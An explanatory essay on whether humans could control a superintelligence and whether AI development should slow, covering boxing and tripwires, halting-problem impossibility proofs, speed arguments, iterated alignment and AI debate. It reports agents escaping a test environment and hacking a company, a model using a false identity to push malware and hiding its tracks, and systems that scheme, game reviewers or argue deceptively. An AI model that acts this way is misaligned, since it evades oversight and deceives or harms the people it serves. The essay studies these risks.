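# Whether humans can control a superintelligence, and the case for developing AI slowly

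## What is meant by superintelligence, control and slowing down

A superintelligence would be an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields of thought and action. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, though the leading AI companies are trying to. The prospect raises two questions. Could people keep control of a system far more capable than themselves? If that is doubtful, should developers build AI only as fast as they can understand it and society can absorb it? Mathematicians were writing about both questions in the 1960s, when the most impressive learning machines played checkers. In September 2026, the heads of three of the leading AI companies said publicly that development should go more slowly.

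### What counts as a superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people "in practically every field", and counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creative work in science. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, rewords this as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The 1998 definition leaves open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but perform much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

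The most important words in the definition are "practically every field". In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) or optimal. A superintelligence has to reach one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. At noughts and crosses, for example, it would play perfectly but could not beat a careful person, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was superhuman only at Go, so it was not a superintelligence by this standard.

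A system can exceed people in several ways, and each creates a different problem for the people overseeing it. Speed is the simplest. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book. A machine's thinking may not speed up by the same factor, because nobody knows how many component steps each thought would take. But even a system that thought only a thousand times faster than a person would be hard to oversee, because it would do eleven months of thinking in its overseer's eight-hour day.

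Another advantage is numbers, since developers can copy a program at will, and the copies can share goals and perhaps memories. How much the copies help depends on the task. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person working ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner. Using lists of major advances, a participant in the reading group claimed that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and he blamed the way science is organised. Another participant, an experimenter on graphene, blamed the problems themselves, saying that he had done the easy experiment and every later one was harder. Neither settled the question, and the first had not published his data, but both give some reason to doubt that a million copies of a good researcher would do a million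 times the research.

Quality is the hardest to measure. A system of higher quality can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they take, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position to this sort of advantage rather than to stronger muscles or sharper teeth. More time or staff would help an overseer with a system that was only fast or numerous, but might not help with one whose reasoning no human could follow.

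### Recursive self-improvement

The route to superintelligence that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It is "full" when no human takes part. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

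A worked example in *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, shows how much hangs on one assumption. An AI makes its first breakthrough in AI research after nine days, and each breakthrough cuts the wait for the next by about a tenth. The waits then form a geometric series:

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days

An AI that starts on 1 January is making a breakthrough a day by about 20 March. Before the end of that month, the waits between breakthroughs shrink towards nothing, unless a physical limit stops the process first. This assumes that each breakthrough brings the same gain in speed. If each problem were enough harder than the last to cancel that gain, the wait would stay at nine days and there would be no explosion. The graphene experimenter's complaint therefore applies to Good's argument too, and the algebra alone can't settle what the true ratio is.

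The answer matters for slowing down because it determines how much warning people would get. On one invented scale in the FAQ, machines take fifty years to go from the level of an average human to Einstein's. On another, which spaces the same minds by how long evolution took to produce them, machines take one year, and five years later they are far beyond Einstein.

### Control, alignment and oversight

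Control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct, restrict and shut down an AI system, whatever the system prefers. Alignment means that the system's own aims match what its makers or users intend, so it behaves well without anyone forcing it. Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check what a system does closely enough to catch and correct faults.

A system can be aligned without being under control, or the reverse. A superintelligence that nobody could switch off might still be aligned, and people would then be safe for as long as its aims stayed right. A misaligned system in a sealed room is under control for as long as the room contains it. Oversight matters for both alignment and control, because people need to tell good behaviour from bad to train a system and to know when to switch it off.

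Bostrom treats the control problem as a relative of an old one in economics, that of an employer who needs an employee to do what the employer wants. Watching how the system behaves is not enough, in his view, because a clever system may behave well only until it no longer has to. Two families of method remain. Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, lists the main forms of capability control along with their snags:

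- Boxing cuts down the system's contact with the outside world. Some contact has to remain or the system is useless, and small leaks are hard to close.
- Incentives arrange the surroundings so that cooperation pays, as punishment and reputation do among people. The economist Robin Hanson thinks shared institutions of this kind matter more than shared values, because they are the reason people trust their neighbours.
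- Stunting holds down the system's abilities or its information. A strong system may infer a great deal from very little.
- Tripwires are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses a line.

All of these methods trade usefulness for safety. The FAQ describes a superintelligence sealed in a cave that offers its guards a cure for cancer. To use the cure, people must manufacture a chemical it designed and inject it into millions of patients, at which point the cave no longer protects anyone. The reading-group notes add that capability control resembles slowing down AI research. Both help for a while, as people look for something better, but a less careful developer may build an unrestrained system in the meantime. Motivation selection isn't temporary in this way if it works, but someone has to specify what the system should want and then confirm that it wants it. A commentary on Bostrom's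 book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), stresses his point that either kind of method has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too strong for anyone to constrain.

Some early readers thought these concerns were overblown. The science writer Brian Clegg asked why people could not simply cut the power, at the power station if necessary. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, called control an engineering problem. He said that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, and that if one did, they would change its algorithms. The first claim is no longer true, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. The argument over control is about whether people will still be able to make such changes when they need to.

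### Pacing, a pause and a ban

"Slowing down" covers proposals that differ in what would end them. Pacing lets capability grow, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. A pause halts the development of more capable models, either until a set date, regardless of what has been learned by then, or until developers meet some test. That test could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. A ban forbids systems above some threshold and has no built-in end, so lifting it takes a new political decision.

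Each proposal has a requirement that is hard to meet. Pacing requires a way to measure both capability and understanding, a conditional pause requires a judge whom rivals will accept, and a ban requires enforcement that does not lapse. Most versions apply only to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time.

### From 1960 to September 2026

In 1951, Alan Turing expected that machines would at some stage take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the first full account of why people might fail to stop them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training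 and play.

Wiener's main argument was that people might come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. To avoid disaster, they have to develop their understanding "pari passu", or in step, with the machine's performance. He compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. This example is persuasive partly because it doesn't require a superintelligence. A machine can escape effective control just by being faster than the people in charge of it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really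 want.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, also emphasized purpose, and wanted machines to have "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he wrote about control as well, saying that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He and Wiener disagreed sharply about speed. Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Wiener called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

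For half a century, mostly specialists discussed the question. Bostrom's book brought it to a wide readership in 2014, and in March 2023 the signatories of an open letter publicly asked for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yoshua Bengio explained why he had signed in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. Progress had surprised him, and he would probably have refused to sign a year earlier. He also wrote that commercial competition was eroding openness in research and that laws take time. He stressed that the request did not cover all AI. The signatories did not claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and for the coming years Bengio worried most about what people might do with such tools. He had little hope that companies would comply, and they went on to build more powerful models.

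The September 2026 calls for a slowdown came from inside the AI companies. They began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of racing to build superhuman systems, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are personal estimates, and the gap between them suggests that they were reached with little shared method. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, with common safety standards and outside monitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed. This call for pacing was milder than the 2023 letter. President Trump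 called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and pointed to competition with China. National Review's editors suspected established firms of seeking rules that would entrench them.

### What systems can do in autumn 2026

As of early October 2026, AI systems can carry out long technical operations without human direction, sometimes against their makers' wishes. According to a Time account relayed by The Week, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own) escaped a supposedly sealed test environment, conspired on an abandoned internet forum and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a separate test by a British government agency, an Anthropic model took on a false identity, tried to persuade a person to add malware to open-source software, and hid its tracks when that failed. Amodei has said that within a year a swarm could be capable of taking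 over the entire internet. Even that ability would fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming the best people by a wide margin in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. No publicly known system meets that definition. Coxon, who is among the most alarmed, described superhuman systems as something the companies are racing to build.

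### Four positions

Most people in this debate hold one of four positions. Someone's view on whether humans can control a superintelligence does not settle their view on whether to slow down. They may think control is achievable but want to slow down because achieving it takes time. Others may doubt that control is achievable but still press on because they fear a rival will build a superintelligence first.

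| Position | Can it be controlled? | Should development slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Control is impossible in principle | No. A weaker mind cannot hold a far stronger one for good. | It should stop short of superintelligence altogether. |
| Control can be extended step by step | Probably, if people use each generation of trusted systems to help check the next. | Only where safety work falls behind. |
| Build no faster than understanding allows | Nobody knows yet, and finding out takes time. | Yes, to the speed at which understanding grows. |
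| Do not slow down | Well enough, by correcting faults as they appear. | No. Delay forfeits benefits and hands the lead to rivals. |

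## The view that a superintelligence cannot be controlled

People who hold this view often call control impossible. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes Yudkowsky's point that "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof rules something out, given certain axioms, or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky added that he had never meant a proof. If a proof exists, more safety research can't help, and people who want to stay in control have to leave superintelligence unbuilt, but if people merely can't see a way, they might find one with enough time.

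### A proof from the halting problem

The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), a first version of which circulated in 2016. It builds on Turing's result from the 1930s on the halting problem, which showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), explains this with a library catalogue that records, for every book, whether a sequel will follow. If an author looks up her own book's entry and does the opposite, the entry will be wrong. Similarly, if a program runs a halting-checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, the checker will be wrong.

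The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it always answers correctly whether running that program on that input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs sealed off from the world, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, once T has stopped, does something that harms people.
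4. If T stops, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful part.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. A "yes" means that T stops, and a "no" means that it never does.
6. Harm has therefore solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program, which Turing proved impossible. So nobody can write Harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, since it has to deal with a world of unlimited complexity. A perfect guard would stop the superintelligence whenever it was about to do harm and let it act otherwise. Such a guard would need Harm, which can't exist, so the guard can't exist either. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* announced the result to the public under a title that goes well beyond the theorem.

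### What the theorem covers

The mathematics is sound, and critics have not challenged it. They object that it concerns all possible programs, while engineers only need to check the particular program they are working on. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this point within weeks, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints one sentence and finishes is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. CSER also rejects the added assumption, because engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is logically fair, but developers have not taken this approach, and today's agents routinely write and run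 their own code.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples supports both sides. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. For tiny five-state machines, the best candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines were still unresolved when the paper appeared. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, so people could work through the particular machines even though no general method exists. On the other hand, the paper cites a six-state machine that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, and any frontier model is vastly more complicated than that. The theorem doesn't rule out analyzing a particular model, but the work could easily prove too hard.

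The theorem is also about a guard that never approves anything harmful and never refuses anything harmless, which is more than safety requires. A guard that refuses everything is safe but useless. A less strict guard could approve whatever it can prove harmless and refuse the rest, including much that is fine. It could also refuse anything that takes too long to check. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to something "arbitrarily small, yet positive", and nothing in their theorem prevents all of those errors from being false alarms.

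The proof does not depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to ordinary software, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, but people open apps anyway. The researchers doubt that the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. There is a good reason for that doubt, though it isn't part of the theorem. Unlike an app, a superintelligence could search for ways around its safeguards. A checker that misses one harmful plan in a million is good enough for apps, but it offers very little protection against a system that can go through a million plans to find the one that passes.

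In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca extended the claim to machines of only human ability, asking whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but employers and prison governors manage people without total control, so the comparison does not clearly support his claim. He also said that if machines never reach human level, the theorem will be just a theoretical exercise.

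Finally, Turing's result assumes unlimited memory, and real computers have a fixed amount. A computer with M bits of memory can be in only 2^M different states. If a program on it, cut off from new input, hasn't stopped after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever, so halting is decidable. Melo and colleagues reply that this doesn't help engineers, because checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would itself need checking by a still larger one. Time is an even bigger obstacle than size, since one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, or roughly 10^301,030. Checking a real machine by brute force would therefore take hopelessly long, though cleverer proofs can sometimes avoid that work.

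### Building systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem. Because nobody can check an arbitrary AI after it is built, they argue that engineers should assemble AIs from parts they have already proved safe, using only operations that preserve the proof. A finite set of parts and operations can produce infinitely many provably safe AIs.

The simplest case is a feed-forward neural network, which always stops because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input has L bits, an examiner could try all 2^L inputs and check each output with a "judge", a function that marks it acceptable or unacceptable. With 100 bits, that would take about 10^30 trials. It takes less computation to run the judge alongside the network and replace any output it rejects with a harmless dummy.

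Agents break this guarantee. An agent feeds its outputs back in as inputs, in a loop that may never end, and a judge that vets single outputs has not vetted the whole run. Melo and colleagues would therefore force an ending. A counter would push the system into a final state within a manageable number of steps (they suggest a limit of around 2^80), and there would be only about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study each one. They also propose a utility function with a growing penalty for time:

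U(t, s) = R(s) − α·e^(βt)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the time the system has been running, and α and β set the size and growth of the penalty. Eventually the penalty outweighs any reward, so the system maximizes its utility by stopping. The counter looks much more reliable than the penalty because it stops the system regardless of its goals, while the penalty works only if the system actually has that utility function.

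Melo and colleagues say that halting doesn't make a system aligned, but only makes it possible to determine whether it is. Someone still has to write the judge, which must recognise harm in every output, including drug designs and computer code that no human fully understands. Stopping a system also has no effect on what it has already sent out, such as a copy of itself running on another machine. The paper refutes the idea that the halting problem rules out provable AI, but nobody has shown that any of these provable systems would be superintelligent.

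### Explaining, predicting and verifying

Yampolskiy relies less on computability than Alfonseca does, and begins with the burden of proof. He says that computer scientists normally establish that a problem is solvable before putting much effort into it, and that nobody has done this for the control of AI. This is a fair complaint about overconfidence, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Yampolskiy is also inconsistent on this point, stating that the control problem is unsolvable and soon afterwards that nobody knows its status with any confidence.

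His main arguments, which he has also made in separate papers, concern three things that an overseer would want to do:

- **Explain** the system's decisions. A complete account of a decision that weighed a billion factors would be too long for anyone to take in, and a summary short enough to follow would leave out some of what mattered.
- **Predict** what it will do. Someone who could foresee every move of a chess champion could play as well as the champion. By the same reasoning, someone who could foresee every decision of a superintelligence would be as capable as it is.
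- **Verify** that it is safe. Whatever tool certifies the system needs certifying too, and so does the tool that certifies that one.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, using Turing's and Gödel's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in ways that nobody can fully predict.

Controlling a superintelligence may require much less than complete knowledge of it, which these arguments show is out of reach. A beginner who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win and that each of its bishops will stay on squares of one colour. An overseer needs to know that certain things won't happen, and may be able to know this without foreseeing everything that will. The regress of verifiers can also end, because a proof-checking program can be short enough for people to read in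 full even when the proofs it checks run to millions of lines. Researchers can measure how well weaker overseers judge stronger systems in practice, and their results are more informative than an argument about complete knowledge.

Yampolskiy thinks people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". His argument has some force because small risks add up. If the chance of losing control were 1% a year, the chance of losing it within a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But if the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. Meeting his standard therefore requires the risk to keep falling, and he has not shown that it couldn't.

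He also questions whether people would even want full control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under the strictest kind of control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under looser kinds, it waits for a safe place, or works out why the passenger wants to stop and finds a rest area. Under the loosest, it takes no orders and drives wherever it judges best for the passenger. Each step away from strict control protects the passenger better from bad orders but leaves them less in charge. Strict control therefore has a real drawback, which grows as the machine's judgement improves, but people can choose how much control to keep.

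### Is control a contradiction in terms?

*On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) argues that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible, so no experiment or engineering could make a difference. Its ten steps reduce to four. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Controlling it means limiting what it can do. Anyone who limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. So a human who controlled one would be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

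This view depends on the claim that limiting a superintelligence takes equal intelligence. As a general rule about intelligence, the claim is false, as Rudnick's own counterexample shows. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which has no brain, infects an ant, spreads through its muscles and makes it climb up and clamp its jaws onto a leaf, where the fungus grows out of its body. Rudnick therefore restricts the claim to superintelligences and suggests that such crude methods stop working beyond some threshold of intelligence.

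Rudnick offers two pieces of support. The first is that Yudkowsky twice played a boxed AI in a text conversation with a gatekeeper, who would earn $10 for keeping him in, and both gatekeepers let him out. That is a good reason not to rely on one person at a text terminal, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of box. The second is that nobody can beat the chess program AlphaZero in a fair game. Rudnick grants that a person might win with days to think about each move while AlphaZero had minutes, or with help from a stronger computer, but he counts these as cheating. Overseers can give themselves the same kinds of advantage, though, by limiting a system's time, information and hardware and by using other machines to watch it.

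Another objection, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that people could give a system its goals while it is still weak, and it would keep them as it grew because it would judge any change by its present goals and see a loss. They compare it to Gandhi, who would refuse to press a button that made him want to kill. Rudnick replies that this isn't "significant" control because nothing guarantees that the goals will last as long as the system does. A cosmic ray, for example, could flip a bit and change them. But hardly any control over anything comes with such a guarantee, and by a weaker standard, setting the goals early would count as control.

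Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show that the idea of control contains no contradiction. They mathematically define shutdown instructability, a version of the requirement that a system follow a human's instructions without inappropriately influencing the human. They prove that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves the human's autonomy and avoids harming the user. The definition doesn't require the human to be smarter than the system. Whether anyone could train a superintelligence to have this property is a practical question that can't be settled by logic alone.

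### Speed and complexity

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, makes a more practical case in *Control Inversion* (2025). He thinks people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they would lose these abilities even with a perfectly aligned superintelligence, because it would think too fast and too deeply for them.

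His illustration is a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells it in *Import AI 435* (2025). Her company does weeks of work while she sleeps. Her staff mean well, but they can't stop for weeks every time they need a signature, so they devise procedures that bypass her. Eventually she is in charge in name only. Clark found this "quite persuasive", and part of its appeal is that it doesn't require anyone to act maliciously.

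For a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person, an eight-hour wait for approval is like 800 hours, or twenty working weeks. Even a ten-minute wait for a supervisor's answer is like about two working days. If checking a piece of work takes a person a tenth of the time that doing it would, one reviewer can keep up with only a tenth of the system's output. A thousand copies of the system would need 10,000 reviewers working without breaks.

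None of this makes control impossible. A system that can't act without permission will wait the hundred days, even if that is wasteful. But the people overseeing it will be tempted to approve things in batches, then by category, then automatically, especially if a competitor has already done so. Aguirre treats competition as a separate part of his argument, but the speed argument depends on it. People can also choose how fast AI systems run. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposed hard caps on the computing power that AI systems use, partly to keep them from operating too quickly.

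Complexity is harder to fix than speed, because slowing a system down doesn't help overseers who can't follow its reasoning. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* argues that an advanced AI couldn't use feedback to keep its effects within safe bounds. It would have to detect and correct those effects, but it would interact with the world in far more ways than its hardware could measure or model. Taken literally, this argument would also rule out a thermostat, which keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air. Control requires tracking only the quantities that matter. The remaining worry is that nobody could write a reliable list of those quantities for a superintelligence.

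The comparison with a chief executive probably makes control look easier than it would be. Slow and badly informed people do control large organisations, up to a point, because auditors, courts and police support them, and those institutions work as fast as the staff do. A superintelligence would face nothing comparable unless other AI systems did the policing. Aguirre nevertheless allows that control might be possible through formally verified systems, built with extreme care and expanded gradually, which is close to what Melo and colleagues propose. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of how companies now work.

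### Aims that nobody chose, and only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made the bleakest version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument starts with training, which adjusts billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well. Nobody writes the system's aims into those numbers, and nobody can yet read them out. Many different aims would produce the same high score in training but different behaviour once the system had new options. Melo and colleagues describe the same risk under the name of inner alignment: a large enough model could do what its developers want during training and pursue something else in use.

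Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite comparison for AI training is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar carried energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might end up pursuing a goal that only resembled helpfulness during training. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to gather resources and avoid interference. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell likewise expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to act in advance against anyone who might interfere with it.

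Testing is also a problem, because people can safely test a system only while it is too weak to defeat them. The decisive test comes once it is strong enough to do so, and if its aims are wrong then, people can't try again. Engineers seldom get a new kind of machine right on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to launching a space probe that nobody can retrieve for repairs, except that a failure would endanger everyone.

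The comparison with evolution may exaggerate how far AI systems will stray from what their developers intend, because developers can examine and retrain a model as often as they like, which evolution could not do. The claim that people get only one attempt also assumes a fairly sharp line between systems too weak to take over and systems certain to succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that classic accounts of the risk depend heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over easily and in many different ways. If takeover is difficult and might fail, a misaligned system has to weigh its chances, and people may catch a clumsy early attempt and learn from it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is consistent with both views, because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without being asked to, but people were still able to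 investigate afterwards and try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their thesis to a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding. They consider control and alignment severely difficult but don't claim that either is impossible in principle, so better understanding could in principle overturn their argument.

### Never build it, or make it care

The only thing anyone has proved impossible here is a perfect checker for every possible program. Rudnick claims to have proved more, but his key premise doesn't hold up. The arguments from speed, complexity and training show that control would be very hard, perhaps too hard for the people now attempting it. Some who make these arguments conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, and they don't need to show that failure is certain if a single failure would be permanent.

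Aguirre would "close the gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and would build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He is open to going further later if humanity as a whole decides to and has the science to do it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. Alfonseca and colleagues quote an older suggestion by Yampolskiy to keep any such AI confined under all circumstances, but it is hard to see why anyone would pay to build a machine that could never be released. A ban also depends on recognising what it forbids, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent. Tests of ability would still give good evidence in most cases, unless the system had a reason to do badly on them.

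Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, also doubts that people could keep a much more intelligent system submissive, since it would find ways round them. But he draws a different conclusion, which in the terms of this debate is to give up control and rely entirely on alignment. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. The baby cannot command its mother, but it gets its way because she cares about it. Hinton therefore wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would go on protecting people after they had lost the ability to make it do so.

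Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build an AI that cares for people. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can choose the aims of a trained system, nobody can choose to make it caring either. A slightly wrong version of care could also be hard to live under. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. An AI with a parent's care might not preserve that agency, since parents overrule small children for their own good. Hinton's proposal has one clear advantage over control, because it doesn't require people to outwit the machine forever. But a mother's care for her baby took millions of years of trial and error to evolve, and developers would have to get an AI's care right before the system became too strong to correct.

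## The view that control can be extended step by step

Hinton's comparison is between a baby and an adult, with no intermediate stages. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, thinks people will never have to manage such a wide gap in one step. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans and doubted that anyone did. But he thought people only had to solve the much easier problem of aligning the next generation of models. OpenAI had just started a project called Superalignment on that basis. It planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align its successors. The team broke up in 2024, but work on the plan continued.

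### One generation at a time

Some of the plan's critics have described it more exactly than its supporters. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, set it out roughly as follows:

1. People confirm that a first research agent, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align Agent 1, and together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is scheming.
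3. If that probability is low enough, developers put Agent 1 to work, and one of its jobs is to help assess Agent 2.
4. The cycle repeats, and people hand over more of the research each time.

This resembles a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves a first case and then proves that each case leads to the next. Both parts have to work here too. If Agent 0 is already scheming, it can sabotage every later assessment, and if one model is far more capable than the last, the older one may not be able to assess it.

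The plan responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that people get only one attempt. Before anyone faces a superintelligence, they will have practised on a long series of slightly weaker systems, with help from the strongest one they trust. But the last system in the series will still be the first that could win a conflict with people, so practice makes success more likely without removing their objection.

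### Why checking can be easier than doing

A weaker overseer can keep up only if checking work takes less skill than doing it, which is often the case. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes 24 divisions when trying each prime in turn, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

Long technical reports are harder to check. Suppose an AI system has written 500 pages concluding that a new dam will survive the worst flood in a thousand years. The engineer who must approve the report can follow any single page but has neither the time nor the knowledge to judge the whole. She can confirm a mistake in minutes if someone shows it to her, but she would have to check every page to confirm that there are none.

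Some questions also lack a clear test. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as a calculation, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a study implies, where experts may disagree about the right answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The dangerous ones are those people consistently get wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and would have approved a report that assumed this.

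Training can make such errors harder to find. Suppose each of the system's early reports contains 100 errors, and reviewers notice 90. If developers train the system to please those reviewers, it may learn to avoid only the errors they notice. The reviewers would then find nothing wrong with its reports, even though each still contained ten errors.

### Debate

A second AI system could help the engineer look for the mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

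In the dam example, one system defends the report and the other attacks it. The report's conclusion might depend on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on ten measurements, for a total of 1,000 measurements. The critic objects to the claim about the spillway, then to the estimate of peak flow that supports it, and finally to the reading from one rain gauge, so the engineer has to check one measurement instead of 1,000.

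Irving and colleagues compared this with a result about computation. A judge working alone can settle only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger. It includes the question of which player would win certain board games if both played perfectly. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply, but two perfect players can settle it by playing one game. In a small first experiment, a judge program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit became far more accurate when two debaters argued over what the digit was.

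Real debaters aren't perfect, and a dishonest one can exploit that. It can break the question about the dam into 1,000 hard claims, chosen so that exactly one is false and neither side can find it. The critic may correctly judge the conclusion to be wrong, but it loses because it can't identify the false claim. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

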